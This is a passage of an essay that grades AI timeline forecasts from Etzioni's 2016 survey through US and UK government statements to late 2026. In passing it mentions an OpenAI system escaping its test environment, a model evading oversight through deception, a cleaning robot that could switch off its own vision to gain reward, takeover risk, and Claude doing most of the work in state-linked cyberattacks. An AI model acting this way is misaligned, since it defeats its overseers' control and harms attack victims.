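Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the last two rows and got 92.5%. The sum is correct, but it combines 20 people who thought superintelligence would never exist with 54 who thought it would. It is equally correct to add the second and third rows and report that 75% of the experts expected superintelligence to arrive.

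The survey's answer options didn't let the fellows specify how far beyond 25 years they meant, though one commented that it would take "centuries most likely". Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, writes that many would have chosen several centuries if they could. That may be so, but someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box.

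Respondents couldn't express uncertainty either. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", because a later date was still more likely. A fellow who saw a 1% chance would probably have given the same answer, but only this lower estimate gives much reason for calm.

News outlets repeated the claim about the horizon but mostly left out the survey question behind it. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, without explaining that the horizon was 25 years. Nature World News (2016) explained that "foreseeable future" meant 25 years, but gave the share as "more than 60 percent", leaving out the people who had answered "never".

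### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had criticised the Stanford report, replied in the same magazine. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. His article's subtitle said few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, but the fellows had only estimated when superintelligence would arrive. Müller and Bostrom's survey had asked about danger, and according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic. That result is more relevant to the subtitle's claim, but if it refers to the most cited authors, as the reply suggests, it rests on just 29 people.

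The date by which an expert expects superintelligence is a poor guide to whether they think it is dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about superintelligence, answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni counted him among the experts who supposedly weren't worried.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed, and the numbers support them. Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Superintelligence would presumably come later, so that respondent would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey. Walsh was more cautious, and thought the results looked similar on one reading of Etzioni's "rather ambiguous question" but that nobody could conclude much from them.

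Bostrom had written that no part of the book's argument depended on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should ignore a catastrophe because most experts think it is more than 25 years away, and observed that the same logic would excuse us from worrying about climate change. BioEdge opened its story by asking whether readers would live long enough to be enslaved by AI. Twenty-five years is not very long, and a reader who was 30 in 2016 will be 55 when the survey's "more than 25 years" begins.

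Their historical example is less persuasive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens, and the history of AI has plenty of errors in the other direction.

Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016, and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the survey as "unique data" and said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk on data, but he did not address the objection that the data were about something else. By November 2019, according to AI Impacts' citation, the magazine's headline had become "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The new headline is milder, but the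 survey had not asked the experts how much of a threat AI is.

### Etzioni's own view, and how it changed

Etzioni's position was more reasonable than either headline. In the interview with Carmichael, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, but objected to treating it as urgent. The Allen Institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. Thousands of teams competed, and none scored above 60%. Having just watched that happen, he had good reason to think superintelligence was a long way off.

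The field also had a long record of false alarms. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni recalled that when a program first proved theorems in logic in the 1950s, people concluded that human-level intelligence was near. Expert systems later raised similar hopes. He saw the excitement over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as more of the same.

By then Etzioni had done something that few authors of reassurances do, and named events that would show the danger was closer. The article "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" proposed four "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas:

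- a program that formulates its own learning problems, choosing what to learn and how to measure success
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- an AI doctor that can interview patients and weigh complications
- a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

In October 2020 Etzioni said that none of the canaries had fallen and that, as long as none did, superintelligence was "decades, maybe even centuries" away. About two years later, ChatGPT could hold the conversation. The first canary is harder to judge. AI now contributes a good deal to research at Anthropic, but METR's staff found that models still couldn't design usable evaluations.

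The scheme's weakness was its assumption about how much time would be left after a canary collapsed. Etzioni promised "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do, but his article did not estimate how long that work would take or how much time would remain. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence..."*, a line-by-line critique, argued that if the canaries die only when human-level AI is close, they are a poor signal for starting a long job.

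At the end of 2023, Etzioni told GeekWire that the past year had been "a wake-up call" and said, "I don't think any of us anticipated just how quickly" it would come. He said the biggest surprise was that AI had gone from narrow to general. This was a candid admission, because his main argument in 2016 had been the gap between narrow and general systems.

In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI - Separating Hype from Reality* (2023), Etzioni conceded that the new systems were unpredictable and might be hard to control, but maintained that they were tools without a will of their own. That argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive, so faster progress doesn't directly weaken it. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with Max Tegmark in which they disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was due to rogue AI or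 human error. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Etzioni, who once thought the subject could wait fifty years, now wants safeguards but still rejects the doomsday view.

### Overpopulation on Mars, and the next few hundred years

The most quoted reassurance of the period included no date. Andrew Ng, who had led large AI projects at Google and Baidu, said that worrying about AI turning evil was "a little bit like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Etzioni repeated the line in 2020 and called it "entirely correct" as long as certain warning signs, which he called canaries, had not appeared.

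The comparison to overpopulation on Mars is funny and makes a serious point about priorities. But settlers would see overpopulation coming for generations, so the comparison assumes that danger from AI would also develop slowly, which is in dispute. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell suggested a closer match, a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI, far more than anyone was spending to populate Mars.

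Ng has softened his tone more than his conclusion. In 2023, after prominent scientists had warned that AI could cause human extinction, Ng still welcomed those who rejected the idea, but he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and arranged to talk to people who believed it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later joined the 2016 Stanford panel, did give a time frame. In a November 2014 blog post, he called it a mistake to worry about developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". No one now alive will be able to check a forecast that long, and it needs much stronger evidence than a forecast for a decade. Brooks argued that recent advances covered one narrow aspect of AI and were a long way from a machine with a mind and will of its own. That was true in 2014, but it could hardly establish what engineers would achieve by 2114. Brooks has since adopted a far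 better practice. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about technology, which he scores publicly every year.

The clearest change of mind came from Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, he said that people in the field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". The same article reports that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, considered superintelligence moot for the foreseeable future. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes his explanation in April that there had been "an unexpected acceleration" and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier.

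### Does "not soon" tell us anything?

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". It begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where people are filling in questionnaires. Most people who are alone report it, but most groups stay put because each person sees the others looking calm. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm helps less by giving evidence of a fire than by letting people react without looking foolish. He argued that nothing would do the same for general AI, so researchers would go on looking calm until very late.

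The second part of Yudkowsky's argument is that experts will call a technology distant whether it is fifty years away or two, since even its inventors can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely in 1939 and built one in 1942. Yudkowsky reasoned that when experts call a technology distant, they mean only that they don't know how to build it with the tools they have. He had once asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, much more tentatively than they had said that general AI was decades off.

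If Yudkowsky is right that experts are poor at seeing general AI coming, their reassurances should lower your estimate only slightly. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of general AI within ten years, and that experts would say "not soon" 95% of the time if it were further off and 80% of the time if it were near. Hearing them say it should lower your estimate to about 17%. If they would say it only 20% of the time when general AI was near, your estimate should fall to 5%. The value of the reassurance therefore depends almost entirely on what experts would say in the years just before general AI arrives.

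Mathematics has since provided a nearly direct test. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Less than two years earlier, the typical expert had thought such a result was three decades away, which is the mistake Yudkowsky described.

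Forecasters do much better on short-range questions with numerical answers. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The worst miss was on a test of hacking skill, where models beat the median forecast by about 20 percentage points. All 80 of Etzioni's respondents were also right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. So "not soon" from experts is worth much more when it refers to a measured trend over a year or two than when it refers to an achievement that nobody yet knows how to produce.

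Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that general AI is near, only that experts can't tell whether it is. The claim about alarms has held up only in part. Bengio's change of mind suggests that ChatGPT's arrival served as an alarm for some scientists, several years before any general AI.

### How the experts' dates moved

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. These surveys avoid the main faults of Etzioni's by asking for probabilities as well as dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which was run in 2016. Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom, and later Walsh, used an easier standard, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

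| Survey | Number of people | Year by which they saw a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Walsh, 2017, AI researchers | 200 | 2061 | 44 |
| Walsh, 2017, readers of a news site | 548 | 2039 | 22 |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The researchers' predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues rather than two, which might explain some of the change, but the obvious cause is the growth in language models' abilities between the surveys. Someone who had planned around the 2016 estimate of 45 years would have found seven years later that the estimate had fallen to 24.

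The readers Walsh surveyed expected human-level machines more than two decades before the experts did. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening and that society might have more time to prepare than people feared. But the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, judging by a stricter standard, already gave a date closer to the readers' than to the experts'.

Individual forecasts varied enormously around these medians. Slate Star Codex pointed out that some respondents in 2016 were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Answers also depend heavily on wording, so neither early nor late dates are very reliable. Grace's team asked some of the 2023 respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. That was almost seventy years later than the date for doing every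 task, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

Grace's team also asked how likely AI was to lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which Etzioni had not asked. The median respondent put the chance at 5% in both 2016 and 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts don't think AI is a threat to humanity.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's team had left the main conferences on AI and ethics out of its sample. The best support for Etzioni's headline comes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam reports that only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. But a researcher can think a 5% chance of disaster is far too high and still worry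 more about misuse, which is already happening.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

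Todd's own forecasts were also wrong. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had also put the chance of AI solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. One cause was misreading trends. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores that seem to be rising slowly can suddenly increase much faster.

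This is good evidence about capabilities, but the record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their own fast scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. People underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but that doesn't mean they have also underestimated how soon it could cause a catastrophe, which none of these forecasts covered.

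Expert forecasts now vary widely. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, before 2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published two days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That is among the later forecasts today, but it is still earlier than 92.5% of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence, if they expected it at all.

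Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave an end date but no probability, and listeners might take "high" to mean anything from 10% to 80%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, but the statement itself includes no date. Alarming forecasts can be as hard to check as reassuring ones, but Legg's and Erdil's can be judged right or wrong within a little over two years.

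## The White House report of 2016 and later US statements

On October 12, 2016, three weeks after Etzioni's article appeared, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Science and Technology Council report on where AI was heading. The report covers subjects from air traffic control to criminal sentencing and makes 23 recommendations. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, so many of the officials who read its conclusions would also have to act on them.

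The report contains two forecasts. In the cover letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people in broadly applicable intelligence within the next 20 years. The main text gives a vaguer forecast about general AI, which the council defined as a hypothetical system whose behaviour seems at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve this "for at least decades".

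Holdren and Smith's forecast is much better constructed than the Stanford panel's sentence of the month before, because it gives an event, a rough probability and an end date, October 2036. "At least decades" presumably means at least two decades, but it rules out the small chance that "very unlikely" allows.

### From a forecast to a policy

The council's report is the clearest case of officials turning a claim about when AI might become dangerous into an instruction about policy. The Stanford panel had left readers to work out what its reassurance meant for them, but the council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It considered some attention to the possibility prudent but said such concerns should not be the main driver of AI policy.

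The council's main argument for the instruction doesn't depend on whether general AI is 15 years away or 50. It held that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. The council said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

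The 2016 White House report said the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. This was mostly right at the time, when even the groups most worried about superintelligence were asking for research rather than regulation. But a government can choose the right kinds of policy in the wrong amounts. Someone who sees a 5% chance of general AI within 20 years and someone who sees a 40% chance might both fund safety research, but would presumably spend very different sums on it. The report put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and recommended a steady increase, without setting a figure for work on long-term risks.

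The argument also held only for a limited time, because the two sets of policies diverge as AI systems become more capable. A government worried only about biased sentencing software has little reason to make companies report their largest training runs, or to negotiate limits on the most capable systems with a rival power. The council's phrase "near-to-medium term" gave officials no way to tell when the argument had stopped holding.

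### Where the consensus came from

The footnote for the consensus claim cites no survey. It gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 is well within the 20 years. The rest of the footnote is about past over-optimism. For example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

Elsewhere, the council explained why forecasting AI might be hard by citing a review which found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding also applies to a forecast that something is very unlikely in the next 20 years.

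The council did describe one survey, by Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. That is only four years after Holdren and Smith's window closes. Suppose the typical respondent saw an even chance by 2040, and the same chance in each year from 2016. The chance of general AI by 2036 would then be

1 − 0.5^(20/24) ≈ 44%

On the British probability yardstick, that is a "realistic possibility". If the yearly chance instead doubled every five years, more of the risk would fall after 2036, but the figure would still be about 32%, which is also too high to call "very unlikely".

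The council had grounds for discounting the survey, whose predictions it called highly uncertain. Many of the respondents came from a conference of enthusiasts, and the survey used an easier standard than the council's definition of general AI. But the council did not explain how it got from the survey's numbers to its own much lower one.

As part of the council's consultation, the White House co-hosted five public workshops between late May and early July 2016. Stanford's AI100 had helped to shape the series, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. One workshop, at Carnegie Mellon University, was about safety and control, and its speakers included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on which he was first author, uses the example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. Leading researchers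 told officials that there was no clear path to general AI.

The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published excerpts from 14 of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, choosing them for their relevance to safety and the long term. They are not a representative sample, but they show the sort of expert opinion available to the council.

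Several respondents were dismissive. Sven Koenig, writing for a society of AI researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized", and that most experts agreed. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that recent successes at narrow problems had created a false impression of general ability. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

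Others wanted research to start early. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding so that researchers could address the problem of aligning AI with its users' values "early rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics that were ready for funding, including how to ensure people can interrupt a system that has a reason to resist. Boeing's Manuel Beltran wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

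The excerpts contain little about when general AI might arrive. Koenig's only estimate was "decades". Hagemann thought that general AI was unlikely "in the near-term" and that the most serious worries about autonomous systems were probably many decades off. The excerpts from companies give no dates, even though the council credited the consensus to the private sector. Commenters agreed more on what to do. AAAI, though sceptical, called safety research urgent and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The comments therefore supported the council's advice to fund research better than its forecast.

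### The milestones

The council's best idea was to watch for signs that general AI was approaching. It had asked researchers how the government might recognise them, and their answers fell into three groups.

| Route to general AI | The council's example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | Not reached for housework, though models now do long software tasks |
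| Unifying separate AI methods | One method that handles applications that used to need several | Reached: one type of neural network handles text, images and computer code |
| Solving specific problems, such as transferring skills between tasks | A model trained to translate English into Spanish that quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached: a single chatbot does all of these |

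These events are warning indicators because they are observable and experts named them in advance. The second and third had clearly occurred by 2023, so an official tracking the list would have had good reason to revisit the 2016 forecast.

The council recommended that its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had written the report, monitor the field, report regularly to senior officials and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It also wanted the government to watch progress abroad, and industry to tell officials when milestones seemed close. But it asked the subcommittee only to "consider" reporting to the public, so the monitoring could stop without anybody outside government noticing. It also didn't say what officials should do when a milestone was reached.

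The closest the government came to official monitoring of AI was the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in late 2023, seven years after the report. Its staff later tested some leading models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and had it continue testing models for threats to national security. This work is useful, but it checks for dangerous abilities, whereas the council had wanted officials to track progress towards general AI.

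The council also warned that if competition made companies more secretive, monitoring would become harder and the public might worry more. METR ran into this monitoring problem in November 2026 with Anthropic's redactions.

Obama told Wired that autumn, in remarks that MIRI reproduced, that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He saw some prudence in benchmarks. If general intelligence developed over "three decades, five decades", he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". This assumes that the signs will be clear, that someone will be looking for them, and that figuring it out will take less time than remains. The milestones dealt with the first assumption, but neither Obama nor the council estimated how long figuring it out would take.

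### How readers took it

MIRI had more reason than almost anyone to object to the words "little impact on current policy", but it called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate at all and supported long-term research. Nate Soares's submission for MIRI had advised against broad regulation, so MIRI and the council were close on practical matters. Their agreement is the best evidence that the policy was sensible for its time.

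Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, criticized the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI should instead be compared to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so "to avoid alarming the public", but he offered no evidence for this. The public consultation, which included workshops on safety and control, is some evidence against his suspicion.

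Hibbard's more useful complaint was that underestimating AI had led to weak recommendations. The council wanted transparency when state and local governments used federal money for systems that make decisions about people. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also predicted that people would adopt talking machines as constant companions, and worried that these machines might manipulate them. He gave no dates, so his forecast can't be scored as Holdren and Smith's can, but chatbots have since become companions for many people.

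Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, recommended the report as balanced and sane in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017). He wrote that it "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity, but the council had spent several paragraphs on them and recommended research. Bundy discussed a dozen of the report's themes and recommendations without mentioning the milestones. If a specialist could take in the reassurance and miss the monitoring that was supposed to accompany it, a busy official could too.

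Bundy added his own forecast, that there was no sign of better progress towards general AI "in the foreseeable future". He correctly described the AI of the day as "idiot savants", brilliant at one task and helpless at others. But if we count ChatGPT as such progress, it came about six years later.

### Evidence and elections, 2017 to 2025

The council issued a strategic plan for AI research alongside its 2016 report. The first Trump administration changed little when it revised the plan in 2019, keeping the seven strategies and adding one on partnerships with industry. The Biden administration's revision of May 2023 went further on danger and listed existential risk from general AI among the longer-term risks.

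President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 changed policy more. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model then known had used, and to share safety test results. The dangers it named included a model that could escape human oversight through deception. Biden gave no date for general AI and did not revise the old forecast. But rules written for the most powerful general-purpose models make sense only if such models need their own policies, which the council had denied for the near to medium term.

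That change followed the evidence, coming eleven months after the release of ChatGPT and seven months after GPT-4. A switch of party can't explain it, because the president was a Democrat, as Obama had been.

The next change came on January 20, 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer, and no technical result explains the timing.

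The events of August 2025 are harder to classify. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was confident it knew how to build general AI. By August he was calling the term unhelpful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing.

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the "doomers" had been wrong. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, presented this as a case that people were still in control. Sacks pointed out that the leading companies' models performed about equally well, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. This was real evidence, but it bears on who reaches general AI first rather than how soon, since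 several companies can approach it side by side.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, went further, calling the notion of imminent general AI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted by *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*. He was right if "imminent" meant within weeks or months. But most of the forecasts that had alarmed people gave dates such as 2027 or 2030. No event in August 2025 could prove those forecasts wrong, though one underwhelming product could make them somewhat less likely.

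*Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* argues that people who called imminent general AI disproven often meant, when pressed, a remarkably narrow window, yet still used the claim to set policy as if general AI were decades away. The council had at least stated its window in years and paired it with a research programme and monitoring. Krishnan's post gave no end date, and the time horizons METR measured kept growing quickly after it was published.

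### The president on superintelligence, autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, Amodei again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails. Trump initially responded by calling safety concerns a "hoax" and saying that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

A softer, time-limited version followed on September 21. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) paraphrases Trump as insisting that robots would not be attacking people any time soon. This is the Stanford panel's reassurance from ten years earlier in blunter language, without its studies or call for more research.

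On September 26, Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his argument that earlier alarms had been false: "You're all supposed to be dead now, because of global warming." Mainstream climate science never predicted that everyone would be dead by 2026. False alarms are a fair reason to ask for better evidence, but they can't settle whether AI could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to record the one warning that came true.

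Trump's other reason was that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and had nothing to gain from cooperation. This argument is about rivalry and would apply whether superintelligence were 2 years away or 50.

In the same week, on September 22, Trump announced that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, which the White House presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord around the same time (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

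The new name makes official statements about timing harder to interpret. In 2016 "super-intelligent" meant a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability, and the council told officials that the prospect of one should have little effect on current policy. Under the order, the word covers software that agencies already use. Until a definition is in force, it will be unclear what an official means by writing that super intelligence is safe, has arrived, or is years away.

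By November, President Trump's position had changed. On November 20th, the day after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed "that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. Both statements appear in the post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), whose title also includes Trump's remark "It may be too super." China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

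The same government was in office for both statements, and Trump did not tie the promise of guardrails to any new evidence. On September 24, he had said of the subject, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On the same day, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments were already discussing what he was rejecting in public. November's announcement may therefore owe more to diplomacy under way since September than to a new view of the danger. Still, promising joint guardrails implies that some danger exists, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a hoax.

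### The 20-year forecast at half-time

Just over half the period covered by Holdren and Smith's forecast has passed, and the forecast has held so far. The council defines general AI as matching a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and the best models still fall short on some ordinary office work.

Ten years without general AI only mildly support the "very unlikely" forecast, though. Suppose the phrase meant a 10% chance over the 20 years, while the survey that the council cited implied 44%. If the yearly chance was constant, the first forecast gave a 95% chance of reaching this point without general AI, and the second gave 75%. Both groups of forecasters should have expected roughly what happened.

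The second half of the window will be more informative. If general AI arrives before October 2036, that outcome will have been more than four times as likely under the survey's figure as under the officials'. If it does not, that outcome will have been only about 1.6 times as likely under the officials' figure as under the survey's. Few forecasters today would call arrival by that date "very unlikely". Even Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation implies a nearly 40% chance by the end of 2036, using the same constant-rate arithmetic.

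The report's policy advice has aged faster than its forecast. In 2016 it was reasonable to address long-term and present risks with much the same measures, but by 2023 the Biden administration no longer did so. The council could have prevented much of the confusion by making "little impact on current policy" apply only until its own milestones were reached. It set no such limit, and in August 2025, after two of the three kinds of milestone had been reached, White House advisers were again dismissing general AI as a guide to policy.

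## UK forecasts with dates attached, 2023 and 2024

Two British documents cover shorter periods than the White House's 20-year forecast, which has almost ten years left. In October 2023 the government forecast the dangers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code, "to 2025". In February 2024 a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, judged how likely AI disasters were within three years and within ten. The government's forecast period has ended, and the committee's three-year period ends on February 2, 2027.

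### Hacking by 2025

The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* about a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The paper, which drew on intelligence assessments as well as published research, is mostly a warning. It called the overall risk "significant", said AI would let less skilled attackers do things they previously couldn't, and acknowledged that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations". But it also said generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", because experiments in using AI to discover software flaws and avoid detection were still immature.

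The probability yardstick at the end of the document defines "unlikely" as about 25–35%. The government therefore saw at least a one-in-four chance that AI would fully automate hacking within about two years. That is not very reassuring, but a reader who skipped the scale could easily have taken the sentence to mean that it wouldn't happen. If the chance of it happening by the end of 2025 was 30%, and the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 was about 40%.

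The forecast's end date is unclear. "By 2025" could mean by the first day of the year or the last, and the paper also refers to "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The government updated the web page on April 28, 2025, but kept the 18-month phrase, so a new reader might count from that date. Judging the forecast on the last day of 2025 is the hardest test and probably the fairest.

The phrase "fully automate computer hacking" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model can break into a poorly defended network and take it over without help or, more strongly, that attackers no longer need human hackers.

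The forecast held to the end of 2025 on both readings. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. It estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI tested several 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, and none completed all the steps, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

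The closest known case outside a laboratory came in September 2025. Anthropic reported two months later that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions in each attack. Claude also made things up, such as login details that did not work, and Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

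### What the tests showed in 2026

In April 2026, just over three months after the forecast's latest possible end date, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

| Test in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
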